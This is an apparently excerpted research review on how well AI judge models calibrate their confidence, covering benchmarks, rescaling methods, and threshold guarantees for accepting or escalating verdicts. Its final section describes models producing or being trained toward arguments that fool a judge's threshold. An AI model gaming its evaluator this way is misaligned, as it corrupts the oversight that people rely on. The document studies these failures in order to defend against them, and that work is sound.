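*JEV-as-a-Judge* includes newer models. Each model had to give a verdict and a probability for every possible verdict, with no explanation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right on 93.1% of the JudgeBench pairs, and on 98% of those where its confidence was at least 90%. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, it was overconfident by at most two points in that range, and by at most 3.5 points in the same range on RewardBench.

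Its remaining errors were still hard to spot, because 25% of them on JudgeBench and 41% on RewardBench had a confidence of 90% or more. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 68% and 53%, so about 30 of its 44 errors on JudgeBench would have passed a 90% confidence threshold.

A third test, HaluEval, shows how a faulty answer key can make a judge look overconfident. The judges had to decide whether supplied evidence supported an answer. GPT-6 Astra appeared to be wrong in 10% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence. A member of the team then checked disputed labels by hand in a sample of 240 answers. After the correction, only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 32 apparent errors in that sample remained.

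The results were much worse when the judges had no reference text to check an answer against. Three models had to say whether each of 200 free-form responses contained false statements. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 54%, but their average confidence was 96% and 94%. GPT-5.4's Brier score was 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always reporting 50%. Some of these human labels may also be wrong, but even if half of GPT-5.4's 88 apparent errors were labelling mistakes, it would have been right only 78% of the time. *JEV-as-a-Judge* does not report GPT-6 Astra's results on this task.

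### Frontier models answering questions

Two other tests from 2026 measured models' confidence in their own answers. They show how much recent models differ, although they did not test judging.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and reporting 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367.

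Gemini 3.1 Pro and the human tester nearly tied for the best Brier score, but the tester had a better idea of which answers were right. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, and Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the tester. The uncertainty terms in their scores, which depend only on accuracy, are therefore 0.143 and 0.208. Gemini's confidence ratings brought its score 0.040 below its uncertainty term, and the tester's ratings brought the tester's score 0.103 below. (The tester's published scores on the four kinds of question average 66%, and using that figure would widen the difference.) One person can't represent human calibration, though. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so overconfidence is not universal among frontier models.

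*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested one model from each of six companies as an agent that searches financial documents. The agent had only the documents it needed in the clean condition, and had to find them in a larger collection in the buried condition. Each agent answered 41 questions three times. The table covers answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more.

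| Model | Confidence, clean | Correct, clean | Confidence, buried | Correct, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 98.5 | 82.9% | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 99.9 | 85.2% | 99.0 | 79.6% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 97.6 | 85.6% | 97.4 | 78.2% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 94.5 | 94.8% | 93.5 | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 94.8 | 92.9% | 93.1 | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 94.4 | 95.2% | 94.0 | 93.4% |

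The models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were overconfident by 12 to 19 points in this range, and those from Anthropic, Zhipu and Alibaba by less than 5. In the clean condition, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave every answer a confidence of at least 90, so flagging answers below 90 would have caught none of their errors. Fable 5 used more of the scale but was miscalibrated in part of it, as it was right about 65% of the time when it stated a confidence between 80 and 89.

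Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents changed 46 of about 1,470 grades from wrong to right. This raises accuracy by roughly three points on average, much less than the largest gaps, although a fuller provisional regrading would reduce those gaps further.

### What is a correct verdict when people disagree?

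Judges often decide which of two replies is better when the only standard is what people prefer. People disagree, so there may be no single correct label. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a judge predict the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer a given answer.

Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 in favour of answer A. A judge that reports 60% for A matches that split. It is calibrated if, across all the comparisons where it reports 60%, a randomly chosen annotator agrees with it 60% of the time. A judge that reports 95% for A picks the same answer, but its report implies that 5% of annotators would disagree when 40% do. Its expected Brier score against a random annotator is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.36, compared with 0.24 for the judge that reports 60%.

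This error doesn't affect accuracy, since both judges choose A. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) likewise finds that models rating the severity of cyberbullying can have the same accuracy against the majority label but differ greatly in how well they match the spread of human labels.

Scoring against the majority label can make an overconfident judge look underconfident. A judge that always picks the majority side is right every time under this scoring, so a stated confidence of 95% looks slightly too low and 60% looks 40 points too low. A judge can be calibrated about what most annotators prefer but badly calibrated about what the next annotator will prefer, so experimenters have to say which one the confidence refers to. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites an argument that ECE is ill-defined when annotators genuinely disagree, because there is no single correct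 label to compare with. As a practical substitute, the paper draws one label at random from the annotators' distribution.

When the question has a factual answer, the same 60–40 split can justify confidence well above 60%. Suppose 100 annotators independently check a sum, each with a 60% chance of being right. If either answer was equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1, so a confidence of 95% would be too low. But if the annotators share a misconception, the majority may well be wrong. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) treats vote shares as forecasts to be tested. If an option gets 60% of the votes on each of 20 questions, it should be correct on 12 of them.

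Current judges have difficulty predicting real disagreement among people. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested a GPT-5.6 model on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the model had to predict how they split. Its error was three times the difference that chance would produce between two halves of the annotators, which is like predicting 84 to 16 when people split 60 to 40. Its stated confidence averaged above 90 and did not track its error.

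Lail distinguishes disagreement among people, which remains however many labels a team collects, from the judge's uncertainty about how they disagree, which more labels can reduce. A second experiment isolated the judge's uncertainty using 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. The judge's average stated confidence was 91 when it was told nothing about a die and 0.4 when it was told only that the die was weighted, although its forecasts were equally poor in both cases. It may have treated an even split as a sound forecast until the word "weighted" appeared, but either way its confidence depended on how the die was described, not on the size of the error.

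### Does training make judges overconfident?

Tian and colleagues leave the causes of overconfidence to future work. A common explanation is that post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant, may move nearly all of the token probability onto one answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on human feedback distorts a model's probabilities, but do not test this themselves. A direct test would compare the same judge model before and after post-training. Khan and colleagues wanted to use GPT-4-Base, which has not been through post-training, but it always chose answer A.

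Radharapu and colleagues tested three judges alongside versions of them with extra training in judging, which allows a partial test of the sharpening explanation. On JudgeBench, the extra training raised the ECE of stated confidence by 0.075 in the smallest judge and by 0.01 or less in the two larger ones. All six judges had already been through ordinary post-training, so the comparison does not measure the effect of that earlier stage. Sharpening is a plausible but largely untested explanation for judges' overconfidence.

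Another proposal is that human raters prefer answers that sound sure, so training teaches a model to sound sure whether or not it is right. This remains a conjecture for model judges, since neither Tian and colleagues nor Radharapu and colleagues varied what the raters rewarded.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) draws on a related argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing, because a guess is sometimes right, while admitting ignorance never counts as right. Demir removed the correct option from 1,670 legal questions, so that the right response was "none of these". Six ordinary language models chose a wrong option in 38% to 86% of cases. Four decision models, which output probabilities instead of text, did so in 30% to 61%. In a pilot that asked for stated confidence, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna stated 91% confidence in its wrong picks. Its expected calibration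 error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two models trained to output probabilities.

Those results fit the argument, but the models differ in many ways besides what their training rewarded. The two most similar models are GPT-6 Luna and what appears to be its decision version, which chose a wrong option in 67% and 61% of cases, respectively. The difference is small, and the decision version also declined more often when a correct option was present.

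There is better evidence about why overconfidence persists once a model has it. Wang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models keep to a few high confidence values, proved that this habit slows its own correction. If a model gives one value 99% of the time, the total gradient that training can apply to its choice of value is at most 0.02, however wrong that value is. They also proved a lower bound on the cost:

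expected Brier score ≥ p(1 − p) + δ² × (share of reports at least δ away from p),

where p is the true chance of being correct. If p is 60% and the model never reports a value within 30 points of it, the score is at least 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while an accurate report would score 0.24.

Wang and colleagues then tested this explanation by training models on examples that used the whole confidence scale before applying reinforcement learning. This improved both calibration and AUROC with all five training methods they tried. The experiment therefore supports the narrow range of values as a cause, at least for models answering questions, but it doesn't explain why the values were high to begin with.

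### Does reasoning commit the judge too early?

A judge that has just argued for a conclusion may then express no uncertainty about it. The evidence supports this for token probabilities. Xu's judge gave near-certain probabilities, and for the reasoning judges tested by Radharapu and colleagues, the highest token probability had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.64 on JudgeBench (0.5 is chance).

Most of the evidence suggests that reasoning makes the confidence numbers judges state more reliable. Li and colleagues asked two small judges for a probability, either immediately or after written reasoning. Writing the reasoning beforehand lowered ECE from 0.118 to 0.087 for one judge and from 0.185 to 0.169 for the other, although the labels came from a Gemini model playing various people. In the question-answering test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low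 reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, with no further gain at high effort. Radharapu and colleagues also got better-calibrated numbers when they prompted judges to reason about their uncertainty in hedged language.

Written reasoning thus seems to remove doubt from the verdict token while giving the model a basis for its stated confidence. This may not hold for every kind of reasoning training. Demir and ffrench-Constant et al. both cite a benchmark on which such training made models worse at declining unanswerable questions.

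### Persuasive text and prior beliefs

In experiments, one-sided consultancies and Zhang and colleagues' persuasive messages both raised confidence in wrong answers. A similar problem can arise in ordinary judging, because a wrong answer can be better written than a right one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* used a benchmark that keeps each answer's content fixed and varies its style. Of the verdicts that JEV, a commercial decision model, gave with at least 90% confidence, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was. Since only the style changed, style must have caused the difference. Stronger judges may be less affected. Accuracy was lower when the wrong answer was more elaborate than when the styles matched, by 8.8 points for JEV and 1.7 for GPT-6 Astra.

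Experiments also support prior beliefs as a cause of overconfidence, but only beliefs that the experimenters supplied. In the panels of October 2026, a judge's confidence in a verdict depended more on whether the verdict agreed with the assigned belief than on whether it was correct. That beliefs acquired in training have the same effect is still an inference. Demir's strongest models could often identify a court's decision from the case's citation alone, so they clearly bring their own knowledge to the task. Hiding the names and citations reduced accuracy by less than six points, but Demir did not measure the effect on confidence. A direct test would record a judge's belief before it sees any evidence, then supply evidence against that belief and check whether the judge's confidence falls.

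## Can overconfidence be corrected, and when can a threshold be trusted?

A few labelled verdicts are often enough to reduce overconfidence, but the correction may fail on a different kind of question. Choosing which verdicts to accept doesn't require corrected confidence scores. Statistical methods can set a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate of the accepted verdicts below a chosen limit, as long as future cases resemble the ones used to set it.

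### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, has one adjustable number, T. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, write it as

corrected confidence = σ(logit(s) ÷ T),

where s is the reported confidence, logit(s) = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns log odds back into a probability. Someone with labelled verdicts picks the T that gives the best log score on them. If T is above 1, every confidence moves towards 50%.

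For the invented judge M, the best T is about 2.7. A verdict at 98% has odds of 49 to 1, and the logarithm of 49 is 3.89. Dividing by 2.7 gives 1.44, which corresponds to odds of 4.2 to 1, or 81%. M was right in 80% of its verdicts at 98%. The same T turns 85% into 66% and 60% into 54%, while M's accuracy at those levels was 68% and 60%. This single adjustment reduces M's ECE on these verdicts from 0.15 to about 0.02.

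Isotonic regression can also correct confidences by replacing each one with the accuracy of its merged group. For M, this gives the mapping applied earlier. Isotonic regression can follow a rising curve of any shape, but it also fits chance variation, which is a risk for M because its lowest group has only 15 verdicts. Platt scaling is less flexible because it only multiplies the log odds by one fitted number and adds another.

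As the example of M showed, corrections that keep the verdicts in the same order do little for a judge that ranks them badly.

### Probes and ensembles

A probe can change that order because it uses the judge's internal activity, which may hold information missing from the reported confidence. Radharapu and colleagues fitted their probes to minimise the Brier score, using about 23,000 labelled comparisons for training and testing. On held-out comparisons with an objectively correct answer, the expected calibration error (ECE) of six judges was 0.074 to 0.213 for stated confidence and 0.018 to 0.075 for the probes. A probe also needs only one run of the judge, while repeated sampling needed ten.

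The probes did less well on JudgeBench, where the ECE of the Llama 70B probe was 0.077 instead of 0.025. On RewardBench, they did worse than the judges' stated confidence. Probes also require access to the judge's internal states, which most commercial services don't provide, and a team may have to refit the probes whenever the developer retrains the judge.

Another remedy is to combine several judges. In Tian and colleagues' LLM-as-a-Fuser method, one model reads the verdicts, confidence scores and explanations of the others, then gives its own verdict and confidence. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and ECE fell from 11.8 to 6.4 percentage points. A majority vote of the judges had 80.0% accuracy and an ECE of 10.8 percentage points.

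Results depended heavily on which model did the fusing. Only four of the 12 models tried were more accurate than the majority vote, and only those four had a lower ECE. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority 46 times and was right 34 times. GPT-4o overruled it 118 times and was right 6 times, and its ECE rose from 39.3 to 44.1.

The successful fuser judged more accurately but was probably no less confident. Assuming Qwen3-235B was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose from about 89% to 93%. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose more.

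### Does a correction work on a different task?

Labels are expensive, so a team may want to reuse a correction fitted on another task. In a paper published in September 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested this with eight small open judges and eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarising and code. The judges gave the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers fitted each correction on 24 labelled answers from one task and tested it on 24 answers from another, which made 448 transfers across all judges and pairs of tasks. They also tried pooling the labels from all the other tasks, and using 16 labels from the new task.

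| Correction | Labels from | Change in Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature scaling | one other task | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Isotonic regression | one other task | −0.078 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Platt scaling | one other task | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | all other tasks | −0.163 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | the new task (16 labels) | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% |

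Temperature scaling transferred better than the more flexible methods, which had too few labels. In 20% of its fits, Platt scaling gave almost every answer the same probability. Afrin and Shihab emphasise that Platt scaling made 34% of transfers worse, compared with 9% for temperature scaling with labels from the new task. Most of that difference comes from the method rather than the source of the labels, since temperature scaling made only 13% of transfers worse even with labels from another task.

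Temperature scaling lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.27 with labels from one other task, and to 0.24 with labels from the new task. Always reporting 50% would score 0.25, so scaling beat that baseline only with labels from the new task, and only slightly. The judges were so overconfident that most of the benefit came from moving their probabilities towards 50%.

Platt scaling fitted on one task and applied to another could do more harm to better judges. For four newer open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made results worse in 55% of transfers. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average Brier score of 0.232 by 0.052 (lower is better), while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task lowered the original score by 0.052.

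A correction may not transfer well even when the judge is about equally accurate on both tasks. The difference in accuracy was only weakly correlated with how much Platt scaling helped or harmed (r = 0.25, which could be due to chance), and the correlation fell to 0.09 for answers written by a second model. Afrin and Shihab show why with a simple example. A judge reports 25% confidence for half of the answers and 75% for the rest, and on the old task both numbers match how often the answers are right. On the new task, the answers at 25% are right 75% of the time and the answers at 75% are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but on the new one every number is wrong by 50 points.

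Unlabelled answers from the new task also can't show whether the judge's confidence is accurate there. Suppose the answers all look alike and the share of correct ones could be either 25% or 75%. Any confidence the judge reports will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of these two cases. Without labels, a team has to assume that a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy on both tasks.

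Better-calibrated scores don't always lead to better decisions. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on pooled tasks, it pushed so many scores below a fixed 50% threshold that the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%. The decisions got worse by the loss measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The alternative is to choose the threshold from the error rate of the verdicts it keeps. *Trust or Escalate*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, does this for judges that compare two answers. The user chooses two numbers: α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable chance that the procedure will pick a threshold that breaks this limit. The procedure has five steps:

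1. Collect a calibration set. In the main experiments this was 500 pairs of answers with known human preferences. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each pair.
2. For each possible threshold, count the verdicts at or above it and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
3. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and lower it step by step. Stop when the bound first exceeds α, and use the last threshold that passed.
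4. Accept new verdicts at or above this threshold and pass the other cases to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold.
5. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, abstain.

Suppose a threshold keeps 200 of the calibration verdicts and 6 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate may be higher. If n is the number of verdicts kept and k the number of errors, the upper bound is the largest rate R for which

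P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

With δ = 0.1, the bound is 5.2%. If the true error rate were higher than that, a sample of 200 would contain six or fewer errors less than 10% of the time. A user who wants at most 5% errors must therefore reject this threshold, although the observed rate is only 3%. With five errors, the bound would be 4.6% and the user could accept the threshold. Small samples make the test much stricter. Even with no errors, the user needs at least 45 verdicts kept by the threshold to conclude that the error rate is below 5%.

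Because the procedure tests thresholds in the fixed order in step 3 and stops at the first failure, it can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ. If someone instead tested hundreds of thresholds and chose the passing one that kept the most verdicts, a bad threshold could easily pass by chance.

Mistral-7B was the first judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo the second and GPT-4-Turbo the third, and the confidence estimates came from simulated annotators. The tests covered summaries of online posts and chatbot answers, and the results are averages over 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test sets.

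| Target agreement | Summaries: agreement | Summaries: coverage | Chatbot answers: agreement | Chatbot answers: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| 85% | 86.1% | 67.6% | 86.2% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 48.1% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% | not reported | not reported |

GPT-4-Turbo agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot comparisons when it judged all of them, so it could meet the higher targets only by abstaining on some. Abstaining reduces coverage. With a 95% target on the summaries, people would still have to judge 71% of the pairs.

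With δ = 0.1, the method should meet its target in at least 90% of runs. For summaries with a 90% target, it met the target in 90.8% of runs. Accepting GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 90%, which would work if the model were calibrated, met the target in only 42.0% of runs. Choosing the lowest threshold whose observed error rate was acceptable, without the upper bound, met it in 47.5%.

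Escalation can save money, but simulated annotators add to the cost. At the 80% target for chatbot answers, the two cheaper judges handled 88% of the accepted comparisons, and with a single prompt per judge the system cost about a fifth as much as using GPT-4-Turbo for every comparison. At the 85% target, it cost 66% as much with one prompt per judge and 2.8 times as much with five simulated annotators. The simulated annotators raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%.

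### Why future cases must resemble the calibration set

The upper bound relies on the calibration verdicts being a random sample of the verdicts the judge will give later. The usual condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference.

A change in the mix of cases alone can break the guarantee, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the judge's accepted verdicts are wrong 2% of the time on easy cases and 12% of the time on hard ones. If 90% of the accepted calibration verdicts are on easy cases, the overall error rate is 3%, as in the example with 6 errors in 200. If accepted verdicts are later split evenly between easy and hard cases, the rate rises to 7%, above the bound of 5.2%.

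The guarantee also holds only on average across accepted verdicts. In this example, the judge meets a 6% error limit on the original mix of cases, but anyone who relies on it only for hard cases gets twice that error rate.

### Why the numbers need not be calibrated

The procedure uses confidence only to decide which verdicts to keep, so rescaling the confidence scores without changing their order makes no difference. If a judge reports 98% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, the procedure counts the errors at 98% and raises the threshold or abstains.

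The method does need a ranking that puts reliable verdicts first, or it will accept very few. The invented judges M and H, neither of which has calibrated confidence, illustrate this for a limit of 15% errors, with δ = 0.1. M's ranking is too poor to be useful. Its most confident group has 12 errors in 60 verdicts, which is already over the limit, so M abstains on everything. H has 2 errors in its top 40 verdicts and 6 in its top 75, which give upper bounds on the error rate of about 13% and 14%. Adding the last 25 verdicts raises the bound to about 18%, which is over the limit, so H keeps 75 of its 100 verdicts.

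Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found cases in which human agreement with the judge did not rise steadily with the judge's confidence. They trained a small neural network to rank the verdicts instead. The network's input is the judge's probability for one answer under many sets of example preferences. Training penalises the network unless it scores a verdict that people agree with higher, by a margin, than one they reject.

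The new ranking helped, but it did not always deliver the promised reliability. With a target of 85% agreement and three judges in sequence, the share of successful runs changed as follows:

| Data | Simulated annotators | Trained ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chatbot answers) | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (chatbot answers) | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 46.9% | 51.6% |

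Both methods fell short of the promised 90% share on two of the four data sets. With a different sequence of judges, both fell short on all four. The trained ranking also requires more prompts. With five examples from each of five annotators, Jin and colleagues' definition requires 155 prompts per comparison, while simulated annotators require five.

They attribute such failures to confidence that doesn't track agreement. This explanation seems incomplete, because confidence that ranks cases poorly should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. If the list of thresholds is fixed in advance, the procedure stops at the first one that fails, however poor the ranking. Chance variation in the test sets could explain some of the missed targets but is unlikely to explain a success rate of 47%, so another of the method's assumptions probably failed in those runs.

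### Accepting more verdicts

A weaker guarantee lets a judge accept more verdicts. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) takes the judge's confidence from the order-swap check and uses a score to set the threshold. Each correct verdict above the threshold adds α to the score, each wrong one subtracts 1 − α, and the total must be at least 1 to allow for one future error.

With 6 errors in 200 verdicts and a limit of 5%, the total is 194 × 0.05 − 6 × 0.95 = 4.0, so the threshold passes. It would still pass under SCOPE with nine errors, while *Trust or Escalate* allows only five when δ = 0.1. SCOPE can allow more errors because its limit holds on average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn, whereas *Trust or Escalate* limits the chance that the team's own set gives a threshold with an error rate above 5%.

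Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE with four open judges on three collections of human preferences. With the error limit set at 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Because these averages are close to the limit, many individual runs probably exceeded it. SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit.

More evidence can also increase coverage. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* searches the web when it is unsure, with separate thresholds for verdicts before and after the search. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and errors limited to 20%, searching raised coverage from 7% to 82% on a set of real search-engine questions. With errors limited to 5%, coverage on those questions was close to zero even after searching. Searching made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, and the second threshold lets it abstain on these.

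The error rate stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. But the basic guarantee applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed beforehand, and the method compares many pairs and picks the one with the highest coverage. The researchers therefore also report a stricter version that accounts for this search.

### A judge that was useful only when confident

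Dooskin's experiments with web pages show the appeal of abstaining and the danger of choosing a threshold after seeing the results. Cohen's κ measures the agreement between the judge's predictions and the outcomes (0 for chance, 1 for complete agreement). On the trials with a statistically significant winner, κ was 0.11 over all predictions, which chance could explain. When the judge predicted only if its vote margin was at least 0.6, it made predictions on about half of the trials and κ rose to 0.31 (95% interval: 0.03 to 0.56).

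That threshold was one of four that Dooskin examined on the same data, so its result may be partly due to selection. In a later test on other trials, Dooskin fixed the rule in advance and accepted only the 33 unanimous verdicts described earlier, for which κ was −0.10. Dooskin estimates that a conclusive test would need about 140 unanimous predictions, so this one neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result. The paper comes from the company that sells the judge, but it also reports the failed experiments.

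### What the guarantees leave out

The methods described here cover only verdicts with two options. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), earlier guarantees for judges did not extend to choices among more than two answers. Other limits apply even to two-option verdicts.

The most obvious threat to a threshold is a change of domain. *Trust or Escalate* tested a mild change, using calibration and test answers from different chatbots. Its method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at the 90% target fell from 48% to 32%. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* also stayed within its error limits when web searches repeated three months later returned many different pages. Neither test changed the kind of question, the change that caused problems for borrowed corrections in Afrin and Shihab's audit.

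Several 2026 papers propose ways to handle larger shifts:

- *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each known type of case and uses a more cautious one for unfamiliar cases or when it detects a shift.
- *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring for drift and recalculating the thresholds when it becomes too large.
- *CS-WCP* (2026) allows for uncertainty about the future mix of known groups. It gives a set of possible verdicts instead of one, and a large set counts as abstaining.

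Monitoring only the inputs can miss a change in the judge's accuracy on them. The surest protection is to keep labelling a random sample of accepted verdicts.

Wrong beliefs that several judges share are less of a problem if the calibration labels are correct, because the judges' confident errors then count against the threshold even when the judges all agree. Judges given a false belief can be more confident when they are wrong, and those errors also count against the threshold, but only if the calibration set includes such cases. The guarantee doesn't help when the people who supply the labels share the mistake. In Dooskin's main collection, 44% of the recorded winners came from trials without a statistically significant result, and the judge agreed with these labels more often than with the reliable ones. Dooskin suspects that the judge and the people who chose the winners relied on the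 same folk wisdom about web design.

Asking more experts might not have helped. Fifteen practitioners predicted the winners of 50 significant trials and were right 48.5% of the time, although they agreed with one another fairly well (κ = 0.53). Their majority vote was right in 24 of the 50. The remedy is to base labels on evidence such as trial results, program tests or proofs, where these exist, instead of opinion.

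Ordinary labelling mistakes also weaken the guarantee, because it limits how often the judge disagrees with the labels, not how often it is wrong. If the judge disagrees with at most 5% of the labels on accepted verdicts, and 5% of those labels are wrong, its true error rate could be as high as 10%. Experts can recheck a random sample to estimate how many labels are wrong. The sample must include cases where the judge and the label agree, because checking only the disagreements can show where the judge was right and the label was wrong, but not where both were wrong in the same way.

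Arguments selected or trained to persuade the judge are harder to deal with. Suppose 1 in 50 arguments for wrong answers passes the threshold. If arguments pass independently, best-of-16 sampling, as used in the experiments of Khan and colleagues, gives a 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%, chance that at least one passes. A guarantee based on unselected arguments does not cover this error rate. A model in training may also learn to write arguments that pass the threshold in fewer than 16 attempts.

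The team could calibrate on arguments produced in the same way as those the judge will face. For best-of-16 arguments, this means applying the same selection to the calibration cases. During training, the arguments keep changing in response to the judge, so the team would need fresh labels at regular intervals and would have to stop accepting verdicts if errors increased. It could also use a separate judge that plays no part in the selection or training, although arguments that fool one model may fool another. Afrin and Shihab also cite stress tests that detect when a model is gaming its judge. Nobody optimised the answers against the judge in their audit or in the experiments on guaranteed thresholds, so neither tested how well these defences would protect a threshold.
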